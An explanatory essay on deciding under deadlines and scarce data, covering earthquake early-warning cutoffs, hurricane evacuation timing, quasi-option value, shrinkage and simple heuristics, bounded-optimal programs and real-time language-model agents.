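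QuantEcon works through a similar problem, with a loss of 100 for either mistake and 1.25 for each observation. The agent should continue only while its probability for one of the two hypotheses is between 5% and 94.5%. If its prior is outside that range, it should decide without collecting data. An agent that must fix its sample size in advance should decide without data even at 86%, because it can't stop early if the first results are clear. A slightly wrong prior does little harm in this example, since the expected loss hardly changes near the best prior.

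### How a deadline changes the rule

Now suppose the ticket offer ends on a fixed date. With the same costs, we can work backwards from that date to find the lead at which the commuter should stop observing, given the number of days left.

| Days left | Stop at a lead of | Chance of error at that lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 3 | 23% |
| 5 | 4 | 16% |
| 10 | 6 | 8% |
| 20 | 7 | 6% |
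| About 40 or more | 8 | 4% |

The commuter should demand less evidence as the date approaches, because the remaining days are less and less likely to reverse the choice. With two days left and a lead of two, the worst outcome is a tie. With forty days left, the same lead could easily disappear, and there would still be time to build a convincing lead the other way.

Even under the best rule, a ten-day deadline raises the commuter's expected cost from $13 to about $28. A commuter who ignored the table and waited for a lead of eight until the tenth day would lose less than a dollar more, since such a lead rarely appears in ten days and the commuter would usually decide on the last day anyway. Most of the increase comes from having too few observations. The costly mistake would be to refuse to decide without a lead of eight and so let the offer lapse.

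### Earthquakes

Earthquake early-warning systems face this kind of decision within seconds. Sensors near the source detect the first, weaker waves, and an electronic alert can reach people before the strong shaking does. A system that waits longer can estimate more accurately how large the earthquake has become, but the shaking spreads in the meantime.

In *The limits of earthquake early warning*, Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) calculated how much warning is physically possible. They imagined a system with no delays that always has an earthquake's location and current size. It can't predict the final size at the start, because large and small earthquakes seem to begin the same way. They measured shaking by the ground's peak acceleration, as a percentage of the acceleration due to gravity (g). Shaking is light at 2% of g and very strong at 20%.

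For someone 65 kilometres from the source, only an earthquake of about magnitude 8 would be expected to produce shaking of 10% of g. Even the imaginary system would need about 18 seconds to tell that one was developing. The waves that carry most of the strong shaking travel at about 3.5 kilometres a second, so they would arrive after 18.6 seconds. An alert sent once the system was confident enough would therefore give the person almost no time to act.

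A long fault can allow more time, because the rupture takes a while to approach. Minson and colleagues considered a magnitude 8 earthquake that begins off the coast of northern California and travels down the San Andreas fault towards San Francisco. The warning time in the city depends on the level of predicted shaking that triggers an alert.

| Expected shaking that triggers the alert | Warning in San Francisco |
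|---|---|
| 20% of g | 8 seconds |
| 10% of g | 19 seconds |
| 5% of g | 33 seconds |
| 2% of g | 48 seconds |

This is close to the best case for early warning, because the earthquake starts far away and the system works perfectly. A resident who waits to be sure that very strong shaking is coming still gets only 8 seconds of warning. A resident who wants 48 seconds has to act when the earthquake has reached only about magnitude 7, and most earthquakes that reach that size stop growing before they threaten the city.

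Whether to accept so many false alarms depends on how bad they are compared with the damage. If the damage would be r times as bad as the protective action, acting is worthwhile whenever the chance of damage is above 1/r. Getting under a desk takes a few seconds, while a falling bookcase can injure someone badly, so r is large and even a small chance of damage justifies acting.

Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, simulated 10 million earthquakes to see how different cutoffs would work. They gave their imaginary system even more knowledge, including the final magnitude at the moment the earthquake began. It still made mistakes, because earthquakes of the same size and distance often produce shaking twice or half as strong as expected. For a user who suffers damage above 20% of g, the results were as follows:

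| Chance of damaging shaking needed for an alert | Damaging earthquakes with an alert | Alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% |

A cutoff of 50% misses most of the damaging earthquakes, because small earthquakes are so common that the few with unexpectedly strong shaking outnumber the large ones. For a user whose damage would cost 100 times as much as the protective action, a cutoff of 50% reduces total losses by 28%. A cutoff of 5% reduces them by 80%, although 79% of the alerts are false. The advice is different when acting is expensive. An emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor costs more than $250 million, so Minson and colleagues doubt that early warning is a good tool for nuclear plants.

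More recent work includes the errors and delays that these calculations leave out. In *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025) replayed recordings of the February 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye through software that the American warning system uses. They also added realistic delays in delivering alerts to phones. The software sent its first alert for the magnitude 7.8 earthquake within 5 seconds, but its estimate of the magnitude never rose above 6.7.

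Whether the city of Antakya would have had any warning depended on the alert cutoff. Marcou and colleagues used an intensity scale on which 3 is weak shaking and 8 is severe. Antakya would have had about 35 seconds of warning with a cutoff of 3 or 4, but no alert with a cutoff of 5, even though the shaking there exceeded 9. The median time to take cover is 9 seconds, so 35 seconds would have been enough for most people.

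Lowering the cutoff from 4 to 3 would have barely helped people in the worst-hit areas and would have sent alerts to a much larger region. Marcou and colleagues therefore suggest that California, which uses 3 for public phone alerts, could use 4 without making warnings of damaging shaking worse. Their test covers only two large earthquakes, but it suggests that an agent can set its standard of evidence too low as well as too high.

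*Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) studies the alerts that Google sent to more than 16 million phones for a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in the Sea of Marmara in April 2025. The system uses the phones as sensors, and it detected the earthquake 5.3 seconds after it began. For weak shaking it sends a milder alert, and for stronger shaking it sends a more urgent one that tells people to take action.

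The milder alert was timely for areas containing 90% of the people who experienced at least weak shaking, with a median warning of 56 seconds. The urgent alert covered only about 1% of the roughly 8 million people who experienced moderate or stronger shaking, and it came 7 to 18 seconds after that shaking had arrived. The system first estimated the magnitude at 4.8, and its later estimates levelled off just above 6, so the area for urgent alerts was too small. Most of the people the urgent alert missed had already received the milder one.

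Researchers at Google calculated the 90% by assuming that everyone had a working Android phone online. Of the 67,056 users who answered a survey about the alert, half recalled getting it before the shaking, and most respondents within 50 kilometres of the source got it during or after. The results for other earthquakes are less favourable. Scimex's *Android's quake detection provides early warning for a third of users* reports that in a survey of over 1.5 million users in many countries, 36% received an alert before they noticed any shaking.

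### Hurricanes

The same problem arises over days when a hurricane approaches a coast. Moving everyone inland can take two or three days, and forecasts are still poor that far ahead. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, give the average distance between where the American National Hurricane Center expected Atlantic storms to be in 2025 and where they actually were:

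| Hours ahead | Average error in the storm's position |
|---|---|
| 24 | 60 km |
| 48 | 99 km |
| 72 | 158 km |
| 120 | 300 km |

An official who waits until 24 hours before a hurricane is due, rather than deciding at 72 hours, can expect the forecast error to fall by more than half, but it may then be too late to clear the coast. Regnier (2008), in *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, estimated the resulting rate of false alarms using a model of storm movement based on past tracks. If officials accept at most a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane that does strike, then given how long evacuations usually take, at least 76% of the evacuations they order will be false alarms, and in some places over 90% will be.

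A high rate of false alarms therefore does not prove that officials are too nervous. They could lower it by waiting for more certainty, but then they would more often fail to evacuate in time. They could also make evacuation faster, for example by improving the roads, which would let them decide using a later forecast. Regnier estimated that cutting the time needed to evacuate major population centres from 72 to 48 hours could save hundreds of millions of dollars a year in evacuation costs.

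In *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, Regnier (2020) repeated the exercise with official forecasts from 2014 to 2018. For some regions that need 48 to 72 hours, each six hours cut from that time could reduce the false alarm rate by more than 10%.

The figure of 76% is probably too high for today's forecasts. Cangialosi and colleagues report that errors in storm track forecasts made 24 to 72 hours ahead have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades. But an evacuation order also depends on how strong the storm will be, and forecasts of strength have improved much less. In 2025, wind speed forecasts made 48 hours ahead were off by an average of 13.7 knots, compared with 10.0 over the previous five years, partly because several storms strengthened very quickly.

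Better forecasts can also give officials more time without new roads. In 2025 a Google DeepMind AI model was slightly more accurate than the official track forecasts up to 72 hours ahead in the Atlantic. Its average error at 60 hours was 94 kilometres, about the same as the official forecasts' 91 kilometres at 48 hours for the same storms. An official using it could have decided about half a day earlier with roughly the same accuracy. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that the model again had the most accurate track forecasts through early September 2026, this time in both the Atlantic and the Pacific.

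Better forecasts appear to save a lot of money. In *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, Molina and Rudik (2024) studied every hurricane that reached land in the United States from 2005 to 2022. They estimate that forecast improvements since 2007 have cut total costs by 19%, or an average of $2 billion per hurricane. They also found that damage increases significantly when forecasts understate a storm, because people then spend less on protection.

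### Acts that can't be undone

An official who orders an evacuation can't get the money back if the storm turns away, but an official who waits can still order one for a while. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher wrote about a similar choice, whether to develop wild land that may be impossible to restore. They argued that this difference gives waiting an extra value, which they called quasi-option value. It is what an agent expects to gain from information that will arrive while it keeps both choices open.

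Suppose a coastal town can spend $10 million now to prepare for a storm. Preparation would prevent $50 million of damage if the storm strikes. The chance of a strike is 25%, so doing nothing has an expected cost of $12.5 million. If the town had to choose now, it should prepare.

But suppose a new forecast in twelve hours will put the chance at either 50% or zero, with each equally likely, and preparing then will cost $12 million because of the rush. If the town waits for the forecast, it will spend $12 million half the time and nothing otherwise. Its expected cost is $6 million, which is $4 million less than the cost of preparing now. If the town waited and no new forecast came, its best choice would be to prepare anyway for $12 million. The forecast therefore lowers the expected cost of waiting by $6 million, which is the quasi-option value.

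Waiting is better only because the town can't recover what it spends. If it could cancel the preparations for a full refund once the danger had passed, preparing now would cost $10 million half the time, or $5 million on average. That is less than the $6 million cost of waiting.

*A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall* (Regnier and Harr, 2006) makes this kind of calculation for Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas. It compares two decision-makers who receive the same forecasts. One considers only the latest forecast and prepares if the chance of a strike is high enough. The other also considers how much better the next forecasts are likely to be. Planning for later forecasts reduced expected costs by up to 8%, much less than the 40% in the town's case, presumably because one new forecast seldom settles the matter so completely.

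An agent can sometimes plan so that it can wait longer before deciding. *D Minus Months* (Regnier and Feldmeier, 2022) describes how the planners of the 1944 Allied landings in Normandy kept the decision open until the last possible hour so that General Eisenhower and his staff could use the critical weather forecasts.

The main reply to the argument for waiting is that waiting can be irreversible too. If the storm speeds up, the town can't get back the twelve hours it waited. Let q be the chance that preparations started late won't be finished in time. Waiting then costs $6 million plus q × $12.5 million, which is more than preparing now if q is above 32%. If q is 100%, waiting is the same as doing nothing.

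Both arguments can be right, because quasi-option value accounts for actions the agent may regret, while the reply concerns the risk of acting too late. An agent has to estimate both risks and check that waiting will bring any information at all, which it didn't in the example of the ferry and the tunnel.

In an earthquake, the argument from irreversibility usually favours acting at once. Getting under a desk after a false alarm takes a few seconds to undo, but a person who waits for a surer estimate may be injured before it arrives.

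## Predicting from very few observations

An agent facing a deadline may have only a few observations. If a new ferry has sailed three times and been late each time, an agent who relies on the sample proportion will predict a 100% chance that it will be late tomorrow, which is far too confident. To do better, the agent has to use something beyond those observations, such as prior knowledge, results from similar cases, or a preference for simple rules.

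An agent can add prior knowledge by treating it as imagined observations. Laplace's rule, which adds one late day and one punctual day, gives 0.80. An agent with good reason to think the ferry is late about half the time might add 20 of each and predict 23/43, or about 0.53, because the three real days have little effect beside forty imagined ones.

If the agent adds m imagined days, and a fraction c of them are late, its prediction after n real days is

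n/(n + m) × sample proportion + m/(n + m) × c.

The number m measures the strength of the prior in days. Whether a strong prior helps depends on how close c is to the truth, as the typical errors after three days show:

| True chance of a late ferry | Sample proportion | Laplace's rule | 20 late and 20 punctual days added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
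| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.37 |

The strong prior predicts very well if the ferry is late half the time, and it still beats the sample proportion if the true chance is 0.7. If the true chance is 0.9, it does much worse than both the sample proportion and Laplace's rule. Laplace's rule helps less than the strong prior when the true chance is near one half, but it does little harm at more extreme values.

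### Borrowing from similar cases

Records of similar cases can show how many imagined days to add. Suppose the other boats in the harbour are late on 30% of days on average, and their individual rates have a standard deviation of s. With a beta prior, the usual choice, the agent adds m = 0.3 × 0.7/s² − 1 imagined days. If s is 0.1, m is 20, so the agent adds six late days and fourteen punctual ones. After three late days out of three, it predicts that the next day will be late with probability 9/23, or 0.39.

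Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls the estimate for one case towards the average of its group. The pull is weaker if the boats differ more from one another. With s at 0.2, the group average has only as much weight as about four days of data, and the prediction is 0.59. The agent still has to decide which boats are similar enough to include in the group, and three days of data are too few to determine that.

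People seem to make some everyday predictions from very few observations. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people questions such as how long a cake will bake in total if it has been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answers closely matched those of a Bayesian who knew the real distribution of baking times, but individual answers varied widely. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei showed that a simpler model, in which each person knows only a small sample of cases, could also account for the results, since averaging many people's answers can make each person look better informed than they are.

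### Why a wrong rule can predict better

Suppose the ferry's chance of being late depends on the day of the week. The seven chances average one half, with a standard deviation of 0.1. An agent could estimate the chance for each day separately, which is the right model, or use the overall proportion of late ferries for every day, which is wrong.

After four weeks, the separate estimates for each day have a typical error of 0.24, because each uses only four observations. The overall proportion uses all 28 and has a typical error of 0.14. It predicts better than the separate estimates for the first twenty weeks, even though it ignores real differences between the days.

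Statisticians divide the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the distance between the truth and a method's average estimate over all the samples it might have received. Variance measures how much its estimates differ from sample to sample. Noise is the error no method can remove, such as the error that remains in predicting a day's outcome when the agent knows its exact probability. The figures of 0.24 and 0.14 leave noise out. The separate estimates have no bias but a lot of variance, while the overall proportion has some bias and little variance. More data reduces the variance but leaves the overall proportion's bias unchanged, so the separate estimates eventually do better. Unlike the overall proportion, a short window increases variance but avoids the bias that comes from old observations.

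In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) fitted curves to random samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. The more bends a curve could have, the better it fitted the sampled days. But a fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree 4, was best at predicting the other days. More flexible curves predicted less well because they also fitted chance variation in the sample.

They then invented a place whose true pattern was a polynomial of degree 3. A polynomial of degree 10 can match that pattern exactly and one of degree 2 cannot, but with 30 noisy observations, the polynomial of degree 2 predicted better.

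The agent can combine the two methods. In the weekday example, estimating from each weekday's own proportion or from the overall proportion gives a typical error of about 0.11 after twenty weeks. An estimate about halfway between the two has a typical error of 0.08. To know that halfway is about right, the agent needs some idea of how much the weekdays differ.

### Simple rules on real data

Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that people and other animals do well with simple rules, or heuristics, that ignore much of the available information. Suppose someone wants to predict which of two houses will sell for more and has several cues, such as living space and the number of bedrooms. A rule called tallying picks the house that more cues favour. Take-the-best starts with the cue that has been right most often. If the houses differ on that cue, the rule picks the house it favours and ignores the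 other cues. If they don't, it moves on to the next cue.

Take-the-best and tallying are usually compared with multiple regression, which estimates a weight for every cue and allows for overlap between cues. In 1999, Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested all three methods on 20 datasets, on subjects such as house prices and school dropout rates. They fitted each method to half of the data and tested it on the other half. Regression fitted the first half best but predicted the second half worst, with 68% correct, compared with 69% for tallying and 71% for take-the-best. Take-the-best looked at 2.4 cues on average, and the other two methods used 7.7.

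A three-point lead is small, but experienced decision theorists had expected take-the-best to do five to ten points worse than regression. In a later test on city populations, it also beat several more complex machine-learning methods at every sample size. Gigerenzer and Brighton attribute its success to low variance. The cues overlap, but estimating the overlaps from few cases adds more error than ignoring them. When the researchers changed take-the-best to allow for the overlaps, it lost its advantage.

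Businesses use similar rules. Experienced retail managers often treat a customer who has bought nothing for nine months as inactive, and this rule predicted inactive customers more accurately than a sophisticated statistical model. Gigerenzer and Brighton also cite the rule of dividing money equally among the investments in a portfolio.

Simple rules don't always predict best. Early studies found that tallying did best when the outcome was hard to predict, the cues overlapped, and there were at most ten cases for each cue. In one of Gigerenzer and Brighton's artificial worlds, take-the-best had no bias but predicted less accurately than the version that allowed for overlap between cues, because its variance was higher. Simsek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, give another reason to use simple rules when data are scarce. They found that, on 63 datasets, these rules made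 substantial progress with only a few training examples.

The most important criticism concerns why the rules work. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love re-examined the house-price data, which has ten cues. Take-the-best predicted better than regression when both learned from 20 comparisons between houses, but worse when both learned from 100.

Parpart and her colleagues showed that tallying is a limiting case of Bayesian inference. They gave their model the direction of each cue in advance and a prior that pulls all the weights towards zero. With a very weak prior, the model behaves much like regression. As the prior grows stronger, the weights shrink and their ratios approach one, so in the limit of an infinitely strong prior, every cue counts equally regardless of the data, as in tallying.

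On all 20 datasets, a prior of medium strength beat both extremes, whether the model learned from 10 comparisons or 115. Parpart and colleagues conclude that ignoring information is rarely, if ever, the best policy, and that an agent should instead give uncertain information less weight. A little prior knowledge can also be valuable, since regression generally did better than tallying once it was given the direction of each cue.

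This criticism accepts that simple rules succeed and explains why. But in the tests, some medium strength works best on each dataset. An agent with ten observations has to choose a strength before it can tell which is best, and it can avoid that choice by tallying.

Researchers also dispute whether people use these rules. One rule, the recognition heuristic, is to assume that a city you have heard of is larger than a city you haven't. In an experiment with pairs of American cities, German students picked the city they recognized 91% of the time, which Gigerenzer and Brighton took as support for the heuristic. In *Homo heuristicus outnumbered*, Hilbig and Richter reply that someone who has heard of Boston probably also knows other facts that suggest it is large. They estimate that the students relied on recognition alone in 80% of such choices, and that 20 of the 28 students did so too rarely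 to count as consistent users. In *Towards Competitive Instead of Biased Testing of Heuristics* (2011), Brighton and Gigerenzer defend their standards for such tests, which include comparing rival models and analysing each person separately.

*The ABC of heuristics* (2026) suggests that the Bayesian and heuristic accounts of the mind may be compatible. In the study, people saw when each part of a device became active and inferred which parts activated others. A model that did approximate Bayesian inference from simple counts matched their judgements at least as well as full Bayesian models and earlier heuristics did.

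### Deciding from a few samples

Bernoulli's 25,550 draws were meant to determine a proportion to within one part in fifty. An agent that only has to pick the better of two options needs far fewer. Vul and colleagues calculate how many fewer for an agent that already has all the information it will get but needs a long time to think it through. A commuter choosing between a bridge and a tunnel can't work through every possible pattern of traffic, but can imagine one likely morning and take whichever route would be faster. Each imagined morning is a sample from the commuter's own beliefs, and the calculation assumes those beliefs are accurate.

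Let p be the chance that the bridge is faster. With one sample, the commuter picks the bridge with probability p and is then right with probability p. Otherwise the commuter picks the tunnel and is right with probability 1 − p. The overall chance of being right is

p² + (1 − p)².

If p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a prediction from one sample is right two-thirds of the time on average. A commuter who knew p would pick the likelier route and be right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, for an average of three-quarters. Guessing without any samples is right half the time, so a single sample provides two-thirds of the possible improvement. Going with the majority of three samples raises the average to 70%, and five samples raise it to 71.4%.

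Drawing more samples is worthwhile only if each one takes little time compared with carrying out the choice. Suppose a right choice gains $1, a wrong one loses $1, and each choice takes five seconds to carry out. If a sample takes one second, an agent that uses one sample per choice earns about 5.6 cents a second, while an agent that uses three earns 5 cents. If a sample takes a tenth of a second, an agent earns the most by using five to seven per choice. Vul and colleagues find that one sample is best whenever carrying out a choice takes less than about ten times as long as drawing a sample.

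They also looked for signs that people think longer when more is at stake. They estimated how many samples people used in 25 earlier experiments and found that these estimates correlated with the money at stake, with a coefficient of 0.61. This is suggestive, but the experiments differed in many other ways, and nobody observed the samples directly.

The argument is strongest for an agent that must make many similar choices, because it can spend the time it saves making more of them. An agent with one decision and an hour to spare gains nothing by stopping after one sample. The result also depends on the assumption about p. If p is usually near 0.7, a prediction from one sample is right about 58% of the time and a prediction made knowing p is right about 70% of the time, so a few more samples are worth more.

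### Rare events that small samples miss

Counting right and wrong choices treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose leaving home later is worth $1 to a commuter on 95% of days, but on the other 5% it makes them miss a connection, which costs $100. Leaving later is usually the right choice, but it loses $4.05 a day on average.

If the commuter thinks of ten days, the chance that none is bad is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Leaving later then looks harmless, and the commuter makes the choice that is worse on average. If even one of the ten is bad, the average looks terrible and the commuter leaves early. Vul and colleagues acknowledge this limit with the example of Russian roulette, where a player who imagines one pull of the trigger will fail to imagine the bullet five times out of six.

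They suggest that an agent could draw high-stakes possibilities more often than their probability warrants. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* similarly proposes that people's tendency to remember extreme events too readily may be a rational use of limited time. The agent can correct for the extra draws by weighting each outcome to offset them. Suppose the commuter draws bad days half the time, ten times as often as they occur. Each bad day then gets a tenth of its usual weight, and each ordinary day, drawn about half as often as it occurs, gets 1.9 times its usual weight. With ten draws, the commuter now makes the wrong choice about 1% of the time, though the correction works only for dangers the commuter already knows about.

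Someone learning from the world can miss rare events in the same way. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students choices between pairs of gambles. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half had two buttons, each of which drew a random outcome from one gamble, and could press them as often as they liked before choosing a gamble to play for real money.

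The students who had to sample usually stopped early, after a median of 15 presses across the two buttons. In one problem, they could choose between 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of 32 points. Of the 25 students who sampled this gamble, 18 never saw the 32. 20% chose the gamble, compared with 48% of those who read the description. In another problem, the students could choose between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the students who sampled, 72% took the gamble, twice the share among those who read the description.

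Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if the students who sampled gave rare events too little weight. Small samples explain much of this. Of the students who sampled, 78% saw the rare event less often than expected from its probability. More people see a rare event too rarely than too often, but the average over many samples is still correct because a few people see it far too often. In other experiments, a gap remained even when people had seen the rare event as often as expected, so sampling error isn't the whole explanation.

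Further sampling could hardly have been worth the students' time, so stopping early doesn't show that they were careless. A point was worth two cents, and the better option in each problem was worth at most 0.2 points more on average. Sampling so little would be dangerous for someone deciding whether to board a boat, where the rare event is drowning.

### When the prior decides

The main objection to relying on prior knowledge is that, with so few data, the prior determines the prediction. The agents who predicted 0.80 and 0.53 had seen the same three late ferries but had different priors. Using the sample proportion doesn't avoid the problem, because that means setting m to zero in the formula, which is also a choice of prior. An agent can check whether its decision changes under other reasonable priors, but if it does, the agent still has to choose.

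How much a mistaken prior harms an agent depends on the size of the mistake and the time available. *Learning in Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) studies this in a market that works like a betting pool. In the ferry example, each agent would divide all its money every morning between "late" and "on time". Agents would then share the whole pool in proportion to their bets on the correct outcome. An agent's wealth grows fastest in the long run if it bets in line with the true probabilities, putting 70% on "late" if p is 0.7. If the ferry was late on the first three days, an agent that followed the sample proportion would bet everything on "late" and lose all its money the first time the ferry was on time.

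The researchers compare two ways of learning the probabilities. A Bayesian starts with a list of possible values of p and updates the probability of each. A no-regret learner uses a method that guarantees sublinear regret and doesn't need to assume that p stays the same. Regret here is the difference between the log wealth produced by the best fixed division of money in hindsight and the learner's own log wealth.

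If its list is finite and includes the true value, the Bayesian's regret stays below a fixed limit. It eventually takes almost all the wealth from any competitor whose regret keeps growing, even if only as fast as the logarithm of time. An agent with Laplace's prior, which covers every value of p, also loses to this Bayesian because it takes longer to rule out so many possibilities.

But if the true value isn't on the list, the Bayesian becomes certain of the closest wrong value and keeps losing money. Any no-regret learner then drives the Bayesian out of the market, however small the Bayesian's error. Even with the right list, a Bayesian can lose to a learner that converges on the truth if the Bayesian keeps randomly giving new observations slightly too much or too little weight, because its beliefs never settle.

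These results concern the long run, and the mistaken Bayesian can do well for some time. If the closest probability it considers is off by ε, Easley and colleagues estimate that it keeps more than half the wealth for a time of order at most 1/ε² against an accurate Bayesian. Against a learner whose regret grows logarithmically, the limit is of order 1/ε³. In one simulation, the true probability was 0.7, and the Bayesian considered only 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3. Its competitor chose among 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3 but learned slowly. During the first 10,000 rounds, the Bayesian held half the wealth about half the time. In the last 500,000 of a million rounds, the competitor held nearly all the wealth.

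The ferry example shows how much the size of an error matters. Suppose the true chance of a late ferry is 0.70, and an agent certain that the chance is 0.80 bets against one that uses Laplace's rule. Judged by the average logarithm of wealth, the mistaken agent stays ahead for about 46 days, while its competitor is still learning. An agent certain of 0.71 would stay ahead for about 48 years. An agent with a one-year deadline can therefore do better with a slightly wrong fixed estimate than by learning the chance from observations.

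An agent that isn't sure of its list can protect itself by giving 90% of its prior probability to the list and 10% to Laplace's prior. In this market, that is equivalent to giving 90% of its money to a manager who uses the list and 10% to one who uses Laplace's rule. At the same prices, the agent always has at least 90% of what it would have had by relying on the list alone. It also always has at least 10% of what it would have had by using Laplace's rule alone, though it may have little more than that if the list is wrong.

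## Predictions that take time to compute, and models smaller than the world

An agent that has chosen its prior and collected its data still needs time to work out what they imply, and a better calculation can give a worse answer if it takes too long. In the example of the wandering ferry delay, the best estimate of today's underlying delay has an error variance of 0.62, while today's measurement alone has an error variance of 1. If the best estimate takes a day to compute, the result describes yesterday's delay. Its error variance as an estimate of today's delay is then 1.62, so the agent does better using today's measurement alone.

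An agent can also have too little memory to hold a true description of the world, and then no amount of data will enable it to learn one.

### The best program for a given machine

The standard theory of rational choice tells an agent to take the action with the highest expected value, given what it knows. It doesn't count the time the agent spends finding that action. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, give the example of a chess program that will choose the right move but may take 10^50 times too long. The agent could try to work out how much thought each decision deserves, but that also takes time and is often harder than the decision itself.

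They propose to judge programs instead of actions. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better on average in the same environment:

best program = the l that maximizes V(l, M, E).

Here M is the machine, l is a program it can run, and E is the set of environments it may face, with their probabilities. V is the average value of what happens when M runs l, including any losses from acting late. A machine can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them is best. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about 2 to the power of 67 million programs, and one of these plays chess as well as that computer can, but nobody knows which one.

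To find the best program in practice, Russell and Subramanian study a simpler machine. It has a list of decision rules, each with a known running time and average quality. If the deadline is known, the machine should run the best rule that will finish in time. If each second of running time lowers the decision's value by a fixed amount, it should run the rule with the highest average quality after subtracting the total loss.

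An unknown deadline makes it worth running several rules in turn. Suppose a quick rule takes one second and is right 60% of the time, a slow rule takes five seconds and is right 90% of the time, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. Having no answer at the deadline counts as being wrong. The quick rule alone succeeds 54% of the time and the slow one 45%. A machine that runs the quick rule and then the slow one succeeds 66% of the time, because it can use the quick rule's answer if the deadline comes before the slow rule finishes.

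Russell and Subramanian tested this idea on a simulated machine that reads the postcodes on letters and sends each letter to a bin. Letters arrive at random intervals, and if the next letter arrives before the machine has an answer, the current one goes to a reject bin. The machine can use any of 40 neural networks, which take from 1 to 40 seconds. A network that runs for t seconds reads the postcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 59% after one second and 93% after three.

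The best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware at six letters a minute, the rate at which both methods worked best. The sequence's advantage grew as the arrival times became more variable. But to choose the sequence, the designer must know how accurate each network is and how the arrival times vary.

For more complicated machines, finding the best program is usually too hard. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l meets it if there are numbers k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every environment complexity n above n₀,

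V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n).

V* is the program's value in the worst environment of complexity n, and kM is a machine k times as fast as M. Given a faster machine, the program must do at least as well as any rival once the environments are complex enough.

They also show how to build one program that works for any deadline. It runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on, until someone interrupts it. Suppose the interruption comes after ten seconds. The program for a 16-second deadline would be good enough, and the runs up to and including it take at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 seconds. A machine four times as fast would finish them in under eight seconds, before the interruption.

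On an agent's own machine, the doubling program may need 40 seconds to match what the best program could do in ten, so an agent with a ten-second deadline has no guarantee of matching it. The factor of four is known in this case, but the general definition puts no limit on k or n₀. A program can therefore qualify even if it needs a machine a million times faster. It can also qualify if it does badly on every problem the agent will ever meet but well on larger ones.

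### When the world does not wait

In the usual model of an agent that learns by acting, the world changes only after the agent acts, so the agent can take any amount of time to choose an action. In a real-time environment, the world changes at fixed intervals. If the agent has no action ready, the environment applies a default action, such as standing still or continuing in the same direction.

In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built three real-time games for language models. In *Freeway*, the player crosses a road full of moving cars. In *Snake*, the player steers a growing snake towards food that soon disappears. In *Overcooked*, the player cooks with a partner who moves independently. Each game advanced one step whenever the model had generated a set number of tokens, the small pieces of text it produces one after another, whether or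 not it had decided what to do.

The experiment compared three agents. The reactive agent had to answer within one step, so it used a model that doesn't reason at length. The planning agent used a reasoning model that could think for several steps and then carry out a series of moves. The combined agent ran both models at once, and its reactive model could read the planning model's unfinished reasoning.

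The planning agent averaged 0.92 with 32,000 tokens per step, on a scale where 1 is the best score any agent reached, but only 0.05 with 4,000. In one game of *Snake*, it based its plan on where the snake had been when it started planning, and drove the snake into a wall. The reactive agent always acted in time but planned badly. Its average fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder, and in *Snake* it went for the nearest food and trapped itself. The combined agent's average fell only to 0.58 under time pressure and to 0.50 in the hardest games.

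Letting the planner reason until time ran out and then forcing an answer didn't help. That version scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for the reactive agent. An unfinished chain of reasoning often contains no usable decision, unlike Russell and Subramanian's sequence of rules, which has an answer as soon as the first rule finishes.

Wen and colleagues also ran the games on a real clock, with one step every six minutes:

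| Agent | *Freeway* | *Snake* | *Overcooked* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Planning | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Combined | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

The agent that thought longest did worst in every game. But six minutes is a long time for one move in *Snake*, and these models are now old.

Newer models are faster but still have trouble. In *Realtime-Bench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 50 tasks, such as winning an online auction or dodging obstacles in a game. The best success rate in real time was 44%. GPT-6 Astra was the best model on repeated attempts, but it completed only 36% of the tasks in all three tries. People succeeded 72% of the time at the games, compared with 32% for the best model, but only 7% of the time at the web tasks, compared with 52%. The web tasks came with detailed instructions that people may have needed more time to absorb.

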